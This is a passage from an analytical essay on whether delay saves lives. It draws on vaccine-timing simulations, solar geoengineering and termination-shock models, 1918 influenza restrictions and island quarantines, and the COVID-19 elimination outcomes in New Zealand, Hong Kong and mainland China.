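Spread evenly over the 232 days, the 8.33 million deaths come to about 1.1 million a month, or roughly 1,700 for every ten million people. With the faster reopening, the average is about 750,000 a month. These averages also give a rough value for delaying infection by a month, because the number of deaths depends largely on the gap between the virus's arrival and the vaccine's. A country can shorten that gap by getting the vaccine sooner or by keeping the virus out for longer.

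Keeping the virus out helps only if somebody is developing a vaccine in the meantime. A country that kept it out after January 2020 gained time while laboratories elsewhere worked on vaccines. If the virus had instead first infected people a month later, scientists would also have had its genome a month later, and the wait for a vaccine would have been just as long.

A month gained just before a large wave, with doses about to arrive, would have saved far more people than a month in which few were catching the virus. The model also stops at the end of 2021, so it leaves out most of the COVID-19 deaths in countries such as New Zealand, which had kept the virus out until then.

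Getting a vaccine earlier can also prevent few additional deaths if the virus spreads unchecked. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* (Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues, 2025) simulates a future pandemic caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus. A country stockpiles a vaccine that protects moderately well against the whole family of viruses, and gives it to people over 60 while scientists develop a better one for the new virus. If nobody restricts contact, the stockpile lowers deaths from 8.6 to about 3.9 per 1,000 people when the better vaccine takes 250 days. The results are similar when it takes 100 days, which suggests that most deaths in an unchecked epidemic occur before either date.

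With some restrictions in place, the stockpile's benefit depends heavily on how long the specific vaccine takes. In one scenario, if that vaccine takes 250 days, a country needs 136 days of restrictions to hold deaths to a given level without the stockpile and 51 days with it. If the vaccine takes 100 days, the stockpile shortens the restrictions by only four days.

Whittaker and colleagues cite work by CEPI suggesting that existing methods are unlikely to produce a vaccine in less than 250 days. Averting the 8.33 million deaths would therefore have required a speed that nobody has yet achieved for a new virus. Responses can be faster when much of the work has been done beforehand. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that health workers in Rwanda began receiving an experimental Marburg vaccine within ten days of the declaration of an outbreak in 2024, because a candidate already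 existed.

### Cooling that hides the warming

The best-studied form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. Volcanoes do something similar. Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the next two years.

Wigley (2006), in *A Combined Mitigation/Geoengineering Approach to Climate Stabilization*, proposed using such injections to gain time for reducing fossil fuel use. Innovations Report's *Stratospheric injections could help cool Earth, computer model shows* describes a "grace period" of up to 20 years before major emission cuts would be necessary. Wigley (2008) stressed that the cuts remained essential, partly because carbon dioxide also makes the oceans more acidic, which reflecting sunlight does not prevent. Other researchers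 developed the idea as "peak shaving", in which geoengineering limits peak temperatures until carbon dioxide levels in the air have fallen.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, call the hidden warming "ecological debt", the difference between the actual temperature and the temperature that atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause without the cooling. In their model, each doubling of carbon dioxide from its preindustrial level of 280 parts per million (ppm) causes 2.3°C of warming. The present level of 427 ppm gives 1.4°C of warming, and 512 ppm gives 2°C.

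Suppose the world reaches 512 ppm and then uses geoengineering to hold the temperature at 2°C. If emissions add 3 ppm a year, the model's figure for a world with no carbon tax, the formula gives the following amounts of hidden warming.

| Years of cooling | Emissions stay at 3 ppm a year | Emissions fall steadily to zero over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37°C | 0.19°C |
| 40 | 0.70°C | 0.19°C |
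| 60 | 1.00°C | 0.19°C |

People would experience the same 2°C in either case. The formula ignores the carbon that oceans and forests absorb. Injection may increase that absorption, according to most of the earlier research that *Change in negative emission burden* reviews, but the size and timing of the effect are very uncertain.

### If the cooling stops

The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) defines a termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after the cooling stops. In the climate models it cites, about a quarter of the eventual response to a sudden change comes within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century.

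If geoengineering were masking 1°C of warming, a sudden stop would therefore cause about 0.5°C of warming in the first ten years, on top of the warming from current emissions. The fastest warming that models project under very high emissions without geoengineering is also about 0.5°C a decade. SRM360's *What is termination shock* describes a simulated programme that starts in 2035, holds warming at 1.5°C and stops suddenly some decades later. Temperatures then return in about a decade to roughly where they would have been without the programme. This sounds faster than Parker and Irvine's figures because they measure against the eventual warming, which takes the oceans centuries to reach.

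Parker and Irvine argue that a shock is much less likely than most commentators assume, because it would occur only if a large amount of cooling stopped suddenly and did not resume for many months. About 92% of the particles would remain after a month, and more than half after eight months. Temperatures would lag further behind, leaving several months to resume the cooling.

Resuming would also be cheap, at perhaps $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. The United States or China could pay this with less than 1% of its income even after losing 70% of its economy. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. If several countries kept spare aircraft, an attack on one fleet would not end the programme, and a government that wanted to end it would have to stop all the others.

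A programme could also end slowly. Parker and Irvine suggest taking 50 years for each degree of cooling, which would keep the added warming to 0.2°C a decade. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) simulates a five-year phase-out beginning in 2050, 2060 or 2070. By Parker and Irvine's standard, a phase-out that short could safely remove only about 0.1°C of cooling. After 60 years of cooling, the world in the table with constant emissions would need about 50 years to end its programme safely, and the world that cut its emissions would need about ten.

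They also found that a programme that cooled the planet by a few tenths of a degree could stop abruptly without causing a shock. Scientists could therefore learn from such a programme and still be able to end it, much as a government could learn from releasing mosquitoes on an island.

Parker and Irvine acknowledge weaknesses in the argument. Countries might not pay for the spare aircraft, just as the authorities failed to protect New Orleans from flooding or the Fukushima nuclear plant from a tsunami. Any poor country that the programme harmed would also be trapped, because the programme would be difficult to stop. And a nuclear war or a very severe pandemic could leave every country unable to continue, exposing the survivors to rapid warming. Scientists still disagree about how serious the danger is. Pierrehumbert, Slingo and two other scientists (2026) urged readers in *Termination shock*,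 a June newspaper article, to trust expert warnings about geoengineering's risks to the planet.

### Paying off the debt

Hartzmark and Shue calculate the chance of what they call a "safe landing", in which the world brings carbon dioxide back down to 512 ppm and switches off the cooling before something else stops it. They assume a 0.5% chance each year that the cooling ends permanently, which they describe as pessimistic. A very cheap source of clean energy, such as fusion, could help, as could machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air at negligible cost.

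If the world has reached 650 ppm with neither invention, the chance of a safe landing is 47%. It is 54% if carbon removal already exists and 64% if both inventions do. The risk is still large with both because removal is slow. At the model's maximum rate of 1.92 ppm a year, getting from 650 to 512 ppm takes 72 years even with no new emissions, and the chance of a stop during that time is about 30%. If Parker and Irvine are right and the yearly chance is, say, 0.1%, this falls to about 7%.

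Removing carbon dioxide without cheap clean energy may not lower its concentration far enough. As the concentration falls, so does the carbon tax, and companies burn more fossil fuel. In the model, emissions and removal balance at about 644 ppm. The concentration stays there, and the world still depends on geoengineering, until another invention arrives or the programme ends.

Despite this, Hartzmark and Shue find that geoengineering usually makes people slightly better off, because it prevents decades of damage before the hidden warming becomes large. Judged from today, the gain is equivalent to only 0.015% more consumption, partly because one of the inventions may well arrive before anyone needs the cooling. Geoengineering makes people worse off if carbon dioxide has passed about 831 ppm without either invention, or if programmes last only 25 years on average and even a moderate debt causes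 heavy losses when they stop. The calculation leaves out any harm the particles do while a programme is running.

Delay is more reliably useful in the vaccine simulations than under geoengineering because laboratory work doesn't become harder while people wait, and the danger falls sharply once enough people are immune. If no vaccine had arrived, people would have lived under restrictions while they waited, but the wait would not have made the virus more dangerous. Under geoengineering, a year of delay reduces the danger only if people use it to cut emissions or improve carbon removal. Otherwise it adds to the warming that a sudden stop would release.

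### Whether people would use the time

Barnsley and colleagues note that governments expecting a vaccine in April 2020 might have imposed stricter rules until it came, or that people might have stopped following the rules because the danger seemed nearly over. Earlier vaccination might also have changed which variants evolved. The simulations with faster reopening show how much some of these choices could matter, but not which choices people would have made.

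Behaviour matters even more for geoengineering, because cooling reduces the pressure to cut emissions. At 600 ppm, Hartzmark and Shue's model gives a carbon tax of about $121 per ton without geoengineering and $33 with geoengineering that never fails. Yet cooling delays the expected arrival of cheap carbon removal by only about a year, from 49 years to 50. This small effect depends on their assumptions about how strongly inventors respond to prices. They also assume a worldwide carbon tax equal to the full harm from emissions, which they call optimistic.

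Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, examines the "rationalist-optimist" case for geoengineering, in which society cuts its emissions while particles prevent the worst heat. He starts from the premise that capitalist society has so far been incapable of dealing with climate breakdown. If so, the world would follow the column of the table in which emissions stay at 3 ppm a year. Wigley insists that emission cuts remain essential, but this recommendation doesn't make them more likely.

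No government has run a programme of this kind, so there is no record of what people do while one is working. Such records exist for epidemics, because cities, islands and countries have held off a virus for weeks or months.

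## Places that delayed the influenza of 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed 40 million people or more. No effective vaccine existed or was on the way, but most comparisons suggest that places that delayed the epidemic lost fewer people in the end than places that didn't. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who studied the American response, said that the major benefit of slowing a pandemic was time to develop a vaccine. "Anything else is just delay," he added in *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007), an article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. If that were always true, the places that delayed the influenza should have lost about as many people as the others.

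### American cities that closed early

A mild wave passed through the United States in the spring of 1918. A far deadlier one began in Boston in late August and spread west over the following weeks. Cities closed schools, theatres and churches, banned gatherings and isolated the sick, but some acted sooner and kept the restrictions longer. Three teams compared the results in 2007.

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, studied 19 kinds of restriction in 17 cities. Cities that acted early had peak weekly death rates about half those of cities that acted late or not at all, but their total deaths were only about 20% lower, according to Scientific American.

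*The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Bootsma and Ferguson, 2007) fits a model of the epidemic to 16 cities. It estimates that San Francisco, St Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City cut transmission by up to 30–50%. Even the most successful cities reduced total deaths by only 10–30%.

The largest of the three studies, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007), covered 43 cities over 24 weeks. It measured how quickly each city acted after its deaths from influenza and pneumonia passed twice the usual rate. The table compares the median results for the faster and slower halves of the group.

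| | Acted early | Acted late |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people in the first peak week | 68 | 126 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people over 24 weeks | 451 | 580 |
| Days from the first restriction to the first peak | 18 | 11 |

The peak was 46% lower in the cities that acted early, and total deaths were 22% lower.

The week's delay that early action appears to produce in the last row is mostly a result of when the count starts. A city that acted a week sooner would show a week's longer interval even if its epidemic ran the same course. Based on the dates in the study, the median first peak in the early cities came 20 days after deaths passed twice the usual rate, compared with between 22 and 23 days in the others. Only four cities acted before deaths passed that level, so early restrictions can't have shifted the starting point much. The early cities had a lower first peak,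 but it did not come later. Any deaths they postponed came in a second wave.

Markel and colleagues name 18 cities with two peaks in deaths, and found none where the second peak came while the first restrictions were still in force. Denver imposed many restrictions, lifted them, saw deaths rise and imposed them again. It ended with 631 deaths per 100,000 people, more than the typical late city. The timing of the second peaks is useful evidence that the restrictions worked while they lasted, because it doesn't depend on comparing one city with another. But most cities lifted their restrictions within about six weeks, so a second peak with some other cause would usually have come after the lifting too.

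### Why peaks fell more than totals

An epidemic starts to shrink when so many people are immune that each case infects fewer than one other person. Suppose each case would infect two others if nobody were immune, which is the low end of the range of two to three that *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* gives for 1918. New cases then start to fall once half the population has caught the disease. But the many people who are ill at that point go on infecting others, so about 80% of the population catches it in the end. The extra 30% is called overshoot.

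The 80% comes from a standard formula, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the number of people each case would infect and z is the share of people who eventually catch the disease. The same reasoning applies to a city that cuts transmission until the first wave dies out, then lifts every restriction and lets the virus back in.

| Cut in transmission | Infected while restrictions last | Infected in the end |
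|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 51% | 51% |
| 40% | 31% | 65% |
| 50% | Almost nobody | 80% |

The 30% cut works best because the epidemic passes the halfway point slowly, with few people ill, and leaves too few susceptible people for a second wave. The 50% cut stops the virus from spreading, so the whole epidemic is still to come when the restrictions end. This is the pure delay Lipsitch had in mind. If a vaccine were coming, the strongest restrictions would save the most people.

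Temporary restrictions can't keep infections below 50% in this example, because the virus can start spreading again whenever more than half the population is susceptible. They can therefore reduce infections by at most about 37%, or about 29% if each case initially infects three others. Bootsma and Ferguson's reductions in deaths of 10–30% are about what one would expect if cities achieved part of this reduction and missed the rest by restricting too late, too briefly, or too strictly for a temporary measure.

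A flatter epidemic can also save people by reducing the number who are ill at once. Doctors in 1918 had little effective treatment, but nurses and relatives could keep patients fed, warm and hydrated. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town fall seriously ill and volunteers can nurse 200 new patients a week. If everyone falls ill within two weeks, 600 get no care, but if the cases are spread evenly over five weeks, everyone gets it. Hatchett noted more generally that a lower peak puts less strain on medical resources. None of the three studies separates this benefit from the reduction in overshoot, and hospitals at the time may not have been able to do much for influenza patients.

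### Whether the restrictions caused the difference

Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, show that much of the difference in cities' restrictions came from geography. The virus reached western cities later, after their officials had read about the outbreak in Boston. Omaha's health commissioner banned gatherings before the city had a serious outbreak, saying he wanted to avoid what had happened in the east. These cities used a few weeks' delay to learn, consistent with the theory of option value, but they could do so only because other cities had suffered first.

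This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because western cities also differed in density, poverty and air pollution. Correia and colleagues allowed for such differences in 46 cities and still found that fast, strict restrictions reduced peak deaths by about 50% and total deaths by 24–34%. A 34% reduction is close to the most that temporary restrictions could achieve in the example above. Strict cities also had no more business disruption than lenient ones, so the restrictions themselves seem to have done little harm to business.

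In *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, Barro (2020) found only weak evidence that restrictions reduced deaths. City governments restricted more when deaths were rising, which can make restrictions look less effective than they were, so he used only the variation in restrictions predicted by a city's distance from Boston and its form of government. Across 45 cities, 47 extra days of restrictions (counting two kinds on the same day as two days) were associated with about 8% fewer deaths. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is also consistent with a reduction of more than 20%.

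Barro offers two explanations for his result. The restrictions may have been too short, since school closures and bans on gatherings each averaged only 36 days, or they may have mainly delayed deaths. He checked for postponed deaths by extending the 24-week window to the end of May 1919, but this added very few.

The records of what cities did are also poor. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, John Barry, who wrote a history of the pandemic, disputes Markel and colleagues' claim that Chicago acted two days before deaths passed the threshold. Chicago's own report shows that the city did little then except inspect schoolchildren, while the state banned public funerals. The most tangible action came 19 days after the threshold, when deaths were at their peak. Barry also doubts that New York ever seriously enforced the quarantine it announced. Barro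 removed that quarantine from his data and got nearly the same results.

Nobody knows how many people obeyed the rules, and Bootsma and Ferguson's model suggests that frightened people also reduced their contacts without being told to. Hatchett replied that the outcome matters more than whether rules or private caution produced it. That is fair if officials can count on the same caution next time. Some places also did well or badly for reasons that nobody has explained. Grand Rapids, Michigan, waited 17 days to act after its deaths passed the threshold, yet had the lowest death rate of all 43 cities. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* reports that wide closures had no obvious effect in Edmonton, Canada.

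### Islands that kept the virus out

Islands could postpone the whole epidemic by holding ships in quarantine. For *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) looked for records from 25 places and found usable ones for 11. Four of these had a strict quarantine, which kept everyone on a ship under observation for at least a day before landing. American Samoa required five days, and the Australian mainland, Tasmania and New Caledonia required seven. For New Caledonia, Australia held the ships before they left.

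| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Australian mainland | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The table leaves out Tonga because the study's figure of 840 is probably a misprint. That figure would make Tonga's death rate almost four times Western Samoa's, which was the worst recorded anywhere according to the same study.

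The virus eventually reached all four places with strict quarantine. It arrived on the Australian mainland in January 1919, three months after it reached New Zealand, and in Tasmania that August. It reached American Samoa in 1920 and New Caledonia in July 1921. Western Samoa, American Samoa's neighbour, lost 19–22% of its people, partly because of food shortages and a lack of medical help. American Samoa, with a population of about 8,000, recorded no deaths from influenza. At Western Samoa's rate, it would have lost more than 1,500 people.

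Fiji and Tahiti let passengers ashore if they had no symptoms, and the virus got in. *Back to the Future* reports that most countries that tried to quarantine ships in 1918 failed, either because the virus had already arrived or because infected people without symptoms got through. The four successes show how much a quarantine helped when it worked, so they overstate the benefit a government could have expected when it imposed one. Quarantining ships was also easier than quarantining aircraft would be, because an outbreak on board was often over by the end of a long voyage.

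Quarantine can't explain all the differences in the table. New Zealand and Fiji both let the virus in, yet Fiji's death rate was seven times as high. Poverty, crowding and earlier exposure to similar viruses probably all mattered. Mathews et al. (2010) suggest that older people in cities had lasting immunity from a related virus that disappeared by 1890, and that this virus may never have reached some remote islands. New Zealand is probably the fairest comparison for Australia, and its death rate was about three times Australia's.

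### Whether the virus had weakened

Australia, Tasmania and American Samoa had no vaccine when the virus arrived, so vaccination can't explain why it killed so few people there. Most of the explanations for the American cities don't fit these places well. Keeping a virus out leaves everyone susceptible, so it does not by itself reduce overshoot.

The virus may have become less deadly by the time it reached the places that delayed it. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection there was milder than on the mainland. The historian Alfred Crosby, quoted by Correia and colleagues, believed that the virus did weaken, but too slowly for a delay of one to three weeks to make much difference. In his view, a community had to keep it out for many weeks or months, as Australia did, to benefit. If he was right, weakening could explain much of the islands' advantage but very little of the difference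 between American cities.

McLeod and colleagues call weakening only one possibility and say that good data are lacking. Direct evidence from the virus itself is thin too. Markel and colleagues knew of only one genetic variant from the second wave, and nothing showed that it was more or less deadly than the others. Nor can anyone assume that a virus will weaken while people wait. Between the spring and autumn of 1918 this one seems to have become much deadlier, probably through a mutation. A town that kept out the spring wave and then let in the autumn one would have gained nothing from the change, and might have lost some immunity. (Neither Markel and colleagues nor Barro found that cities with a worse spring had a milder autumn.)

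If the virus weakened, it did so while spreading through populations that had not kept it out. Australia and American Samoa could benefit from a change elsewhere, just as Omaha benefited from Boston's experience. Starting the whole pandemic a year later would not have given them this advantage.

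## Places that kept COVID-19 out until vaccines arrived

In 2020 several governments closed their borders to keep COVID-19 out while laboratories worked on vaccines. The virus later spread widely in all of these places, so they postponed their epidemics without preventing them. Delay alone would have moved the same deaths back by a year or two, but New Zealand ended up with far fewer deaths than most comparable countries. Hong Kong held the virus off for about as long, but most of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when it spread, and the city went through one of the deadliest waves recorded anywhere.

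### Excess mortality in 193 countries

Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared age-adjusted estimates of excess mortality in 193 countries in 2020 and 2021. They used published accounts of each country's policy to identify five that openly tried to keep the virus out or stamp out every outbreak: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Over the two years, these five averaged 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the other 188 averaged 166.5 more than expected.

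Much of that gap has little to do with strategy. The 188 include sub-Saharan Africa, where the average was 312, while four of the five are rich. Western Europe, where most governments tried to slow the virus rather than eliminate it, averaged 27. The five therefore did better than Western Europe by about 30 deaths per 100,000, compared with 169 against the 188. A government that tried to keep the virus out and failed within weeks would probably also have ended up among the 188. As with the quarantines of 1918, the five's average shows only what exclusion achieved where it succeeded.

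The 48 island countries averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 194 elsewhere. Among islands that at some point banned arrivals from every region, those that kept the ban longer had fewer deaths. The length of the ban and the country's wealth together accounted for 58% of the variation in deaths among these islands. In mainland countries, the length of the ban made almost no difference.

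It is hard to tell how much of the islands' advantage came from closing the border. A country has more reason to keep its border shut while the virus is still outside, so low deaths can be a cause of long closures as well as a result. Nine islands never imposed a full ban, and their average was only 27.5. When Boyd and colleagues adjusted for government corruption, using data for 19 islands, the estimated effect of a longer ban was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Governments that managed their borders well may have managed other things well too.

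All 12 Pacific island countries in the study imposed a full ban, so there is no Pacific country without one to compare them with. The six with the longest bans each have an average excess mortality of exactly zero. Real death counts would vary, so the zeros probably reflect an assumption in the database.

The comparison also stops at the end of 2021, before the virus had spread widely in most of the five. It is good evidence that exclusion saved lives while it lasted, but later records are needed to tell whether the people it saved survived the epidemic when it came.

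### New Zealand after it gave up elimination

New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone but citizens and residents in March 2020, and later made arrivals spend 14 days in supervised quarantine. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* (Blair, de Pasquale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the country had recorded 26 deaths and fewer than 3,000 cases by August 1, 2021. Vaccination had started that February with older people, but only 15% of the population had received two doses by August. The more contagious delta variant arrived that month, and contact tracing could not contain it. The government gave up elimination in October, when more than 60% of people had two doses. It lifted the full ban on arrivals in February 2022, and the omicron variant spread through the country that year.

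Deaths in New Zealand were unusually low in 2020, partly because the closed border and lockdowns also kept influenza out. They rose above normal in 2022 and 2023, and death rates were highest during the largest COVID-19 waves. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2025) estimates that there were about 2,850 more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023, an excess of 2.0%. Comparable countries had excess mortality close to 10%.

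Their earlier estimate was 0.7%. They raised it after the 2023 census showed that New Zealand had fewer residents than officials had thought, especially over the age of 90, which lowered the number of deaths expected without a pandemic. The total also depends on the baseline years. Using 2016–2019 gives about 300 fewer deaths than expected and using 2011–2019 gives about 4,100 more, but New Zealand is far below 10% with every baseline.

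Elimination moved some deaths from 2020 and 2021 to 2022 and 2023. With the same baseline, New Zealand had about 900 excess deaths by the end of 2022 and roughly 1,950 more in 2023 alone. Some critics argue that elimination only postponed deaths, but the four-year total already includes any that the closed border delayed until 2022 or 2023. If most deaths had only been postponed, New Zealand's total would have caught up with the others.

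Most of New Zealand's early advantage over Britain seems to have lasted through two years of widespread infection. The Public Health Communication Centre in New Zealand calculated that the country would have had 13,700 more deaths in the first two years of the pandemic at Britain's rate, 9,470 more at Sweden's and 5,530 more at Denmark's. (These figures imply larger gaps than Boyd and colleagues' rates, partly because adjusting for age reduces the weight of deaths among the old.) By the end of 2023, excess mortality was about 10% in Britain and 2.0% in New Zealand, a difference of about 11,000 deaths in a country of New Zealand's size. The two calculations use different methods, so the comparison is rough.

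Plank (2025), in *Counting the true toll of the Covid-19 pandemic in New Zealand*, attributes the lasting reduction in deaths to vaccination before exposure. He adds that the age-adjusted death rate in 2024 was below its pre-pandemic level. This is weaker evidence that deaths did not catch up later, because death rates usually fall over time and he was writing before the census revision. Plank led the group that advised the government on modelling, so he has an interest in the answer. But he and his colleagues published their data and code, and their revision moved the estimate against their earlier conclusion.

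The economist John Gibson had argued that New Zealand's true excess mortality was much higher, because migration stopped and a smaller population should have had fewer deaths. Plank replied that migrants tend to be young, while the number of old people, who account for most deaths, kept growing as expected.

New Zealand vaccinated some groups faster than others during the delay. In mid-October 2021, about 84% of New Zealanders of European descent had received a first dose, compared with about 63% of Māori. Blair and colleagues point to a shortage of vaccination centres in rural Māori communities and to distrust of the government. Māori health workers had also warned that the official high-risk group, which started at age 70, left out Māori in their fifties and sixties who were in danger. A national average can therefore hide groups that needed a longer delay.

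### Hong Kong's unvaccinated old people

Hong Kong recorded only 211 deaths from locally caught COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. It isolated every confirmed case, quarantined close contacts and closed schools. Adults could get a free vaccine from late February 2021, and 64% of the population had two doses by January 1, 2022, according to *Real-world COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against the Omicron BA.2 variant*, but uptake was only about 25% among people aged 80 or over. Almost nobody had immunity from an earlier infection.

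Omicron began spreading in Hong Kong at the start of 2022. Cases rose from fewer than 200 a day in early February to almost 77,000 on March 3. In *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage*, Smith, Hakim and colleagues (2022) counted 5,906 deaths between January 6 and March 21, and the death rate was among the highest reported anywhere in the pandemic up to then.

Xin, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*, estimated that Hong Kong had about 13,500 more deaths in 2022 than expected, an excess of 27%. Officials confirmed 12,228 COVID-19 deaths, a roughly similar number. The excess was 2,354 per 100,000 among people aged 80 or over and 260 per 100,000 among those aged 65 to 79. People under 45 accounted for less than 2% of the total. Most of those who died were unvaccinated older adults.

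| | New Zealand | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020–2023 | 2022 only |
| Excess deaths | About 2,850 | About 13,500 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 56 | 184 |
| Excess as a share of one normal year's deaths | 8% | 27% |

The last row partly adjusts for the difference in age between the two populations. Hong Kong lost more than three times as large a share in one year as New Zealand did in four years.

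Few additional vaccinations would have been needed to change this. About 400,000 people in Hong Kong were 80 or over, and about 9,200 of the excess deaths were in this group. If vaccination reduced an old person's risk of dying in the wave by 80%, and vaccinated and unvaccinated people would otherwise have faced the same danger, every 55 additional vaccinations in this group would have prevented at least one death on average.

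| Share of over-80s vaccinated | Deaths among over-80s |
|---|---|
| 25% (roughly the actual share) | 9,200 |
| 50% | 6,900 |
| 75% | 4,600 |
| 95% | 2,800 |

Raising the share from 25% to 95% would have meant vaccinating about 280,000 more people, less than 4% of the city's population, and would have saved about 6,400 lives. Hong Kong had the capacity, since it gave two doses to 4.7 million people in ten months. The extra vaccinations might have saved even more lives, because the case fatality rate roughly tripled during the peak weeks. Xin and colleagues think the likely reason was extreme pressure on hospitals, and fewer severe cases would have reduced that pressure.

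The authorities' success at containing the virus may have contributed to the failure. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* gives two reasons for the lack of urgency in vaccinating vulnerable people: the city had controlled the virus for two years, and officials intended to continue containment whatever the vaccination rate. Like the funders in the earlier thirty-year example, officials seem to have neglected the defence because the danger looked distant. The share of the whole population with two doses rose from 64% to 89% in the seven months after the virus broke through containment, although part of that increase came from younger children becoming eligible.

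Singapore treated containment as a temporary measure until vulnerable people had their doses, and recorded much lower death rates from omicron. Cao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The shift of percent excess mortality from zero-COVID policy to living-with-COVID policy*, estimated that deaths in Singapore still averaged 24% above expected during the delta outbreak of late 2021, 24% during the omicron outbreak of early 2022 and about 19% during another outbreak that summer. Their figure for Hong Kong in the first half of 2022 was 71%. They projected expected deaths from past trends in total deaths without adjusting for age, so an ageing population could make these percentages too high. The Singapore averages cover only the outbreak months, so they overstate the excess for a whole year.

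### Mainland China

Mainland China kept its zero-COVID policy until December 2022, nine months after Hong Kong's wave peaked. By then the policy had become very hard to maintain, with large outbreaks in Shenzhen, Jilin and Shanghai earlier that year. When the government abandoned the policy, the virus spread through a population of about 1.4 billion, most of whom had never been infected.

China's death toll is uncertain. *The Global COVID-19 Pandemic Experience* (Park, 2025) estimated 1,607 COVID-19 deaths per million people by 2025, half its rate for the United States, Britain, Italy and Brazil. That would be about 2.3 million deaths. Applying Hong Kong's 2022 excess mortality rate to mainland China would give about 2.6 million, though the two populations differed in age and vaccination.

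Neither number deserves much confidence. Park warns that reporting rules in China may have changed during the pandemic, and if the records missed deaths, his estimate is too low. It could also be too high, because his method projected more deaths than countries with complete records reported. If 1,607 is roughly right, China's long delay still halved deaths compared with countries that let the virus spread early, but China did little better than Hong Kong despite the nine months it had after Hong Kong's disaster.

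Park suggests instead that a low level of infection along the way saves lives by building immunity. He points to Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand, which kept strict controls longer than Japan and had more deaths per person by the end of 2022. The comparison involves few countries, which also differed in vaccination and in how they counted deaths, and in one of his comparisons New Zealand had the same low cumulative death rate as Japan at that point. Infection also gives immunity only to those who survive it, whereas a vaccine can protect the oldest people before they are exposed. Hong Kong's experience is still consistent with part of his argument, that a population that has avoided a virus completely is in more danger when it arrives if vaccination has not replaced the missing immunity.

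### Whether omicron was simply milder

Places that kept COVID-19 out until 2022 faced the omicron variant, which was less dangerous than delta, so New Zealand might have had few deaths even without vaccinating anyone. Places that delayed the 1918 influenza may also have benefited from a milder virus.

Omicron infected many old people in Hong Kong who had neither been vaccinated nor previously infected, so deaths there help show whether the variant itself was milder. *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant, Hong Kong, January–March 2022* compares the risk of death for unvaccinated patients early in the wave with the risk in earlier waves, and finds the two generally similar at each age. The risk may have been slightly lower in the omicron wave for people over 80 who had not completed their first course of vaccine. The comparison rests on few deaths, and Hong Kong's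 earlier waves came mostly before delta. But it suggests that omicron was about as dangerous to an unprotected person as the original virus, and that waiting for a milder variant would not have been enough without vaccines.

Besides vaccines, by 2022 doctors had better ways of treating severe cases, and effective antiviral drugs had begun to appear. Hong Kong had most of the same knowledge but still had a very high death rate, so these advances can't have been a substitute for vaccinating old people. They may have helped more in places whose hospitals were not overwhelmed.

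### Deaths that would have happened anyway

A version of the objection about displaced deaths also applies to the waves themselves. Many victims were old and frail, and some might have died of something else within months. If so, preventing a wave would save few years of life.

Xin and colleagues found some sign that COVID-19 in Hong Kong killed people who would soon have died anyway. Cancer deaths in 2022 were about 3 per 100,000 below the expected number, perhaps because COVID-19 killed some cancer patients first. Among people over 80, there were also about 130 fewer excess deaths than confirmed COVID-19 deaths between July and early November. Both effects are tiny compared with the excess of 184 per 100,000 for the whole year. Excess mortality for a year leaves out victims who would have died before the year ended anyway, so the great majority of Hong Kong's victims would have lived at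 least into 2023. The figures don't show how much longer they would have lived.

If a closed border only postponed someone's death from 2020 to 2022, that person still gained two years. For an 85-year-old, that could be a large part of their remaining life, although the value of those years depended on how much of that time they spent in isolation.

### What the waiting cost

Keeping the virus out does not require constant restrictions. A lockdown that eliminates an outbreak can end after a few weeks, while one that only slows an epidemic usually has to continue or be repeated. Before the delta variant, New Zealanders lived for months at a time with almost no domestic restrictions. Schools closed during lockdowns, so how much schooling children missed depended largely on how often the virus got in and how quickly the country eliminated it.

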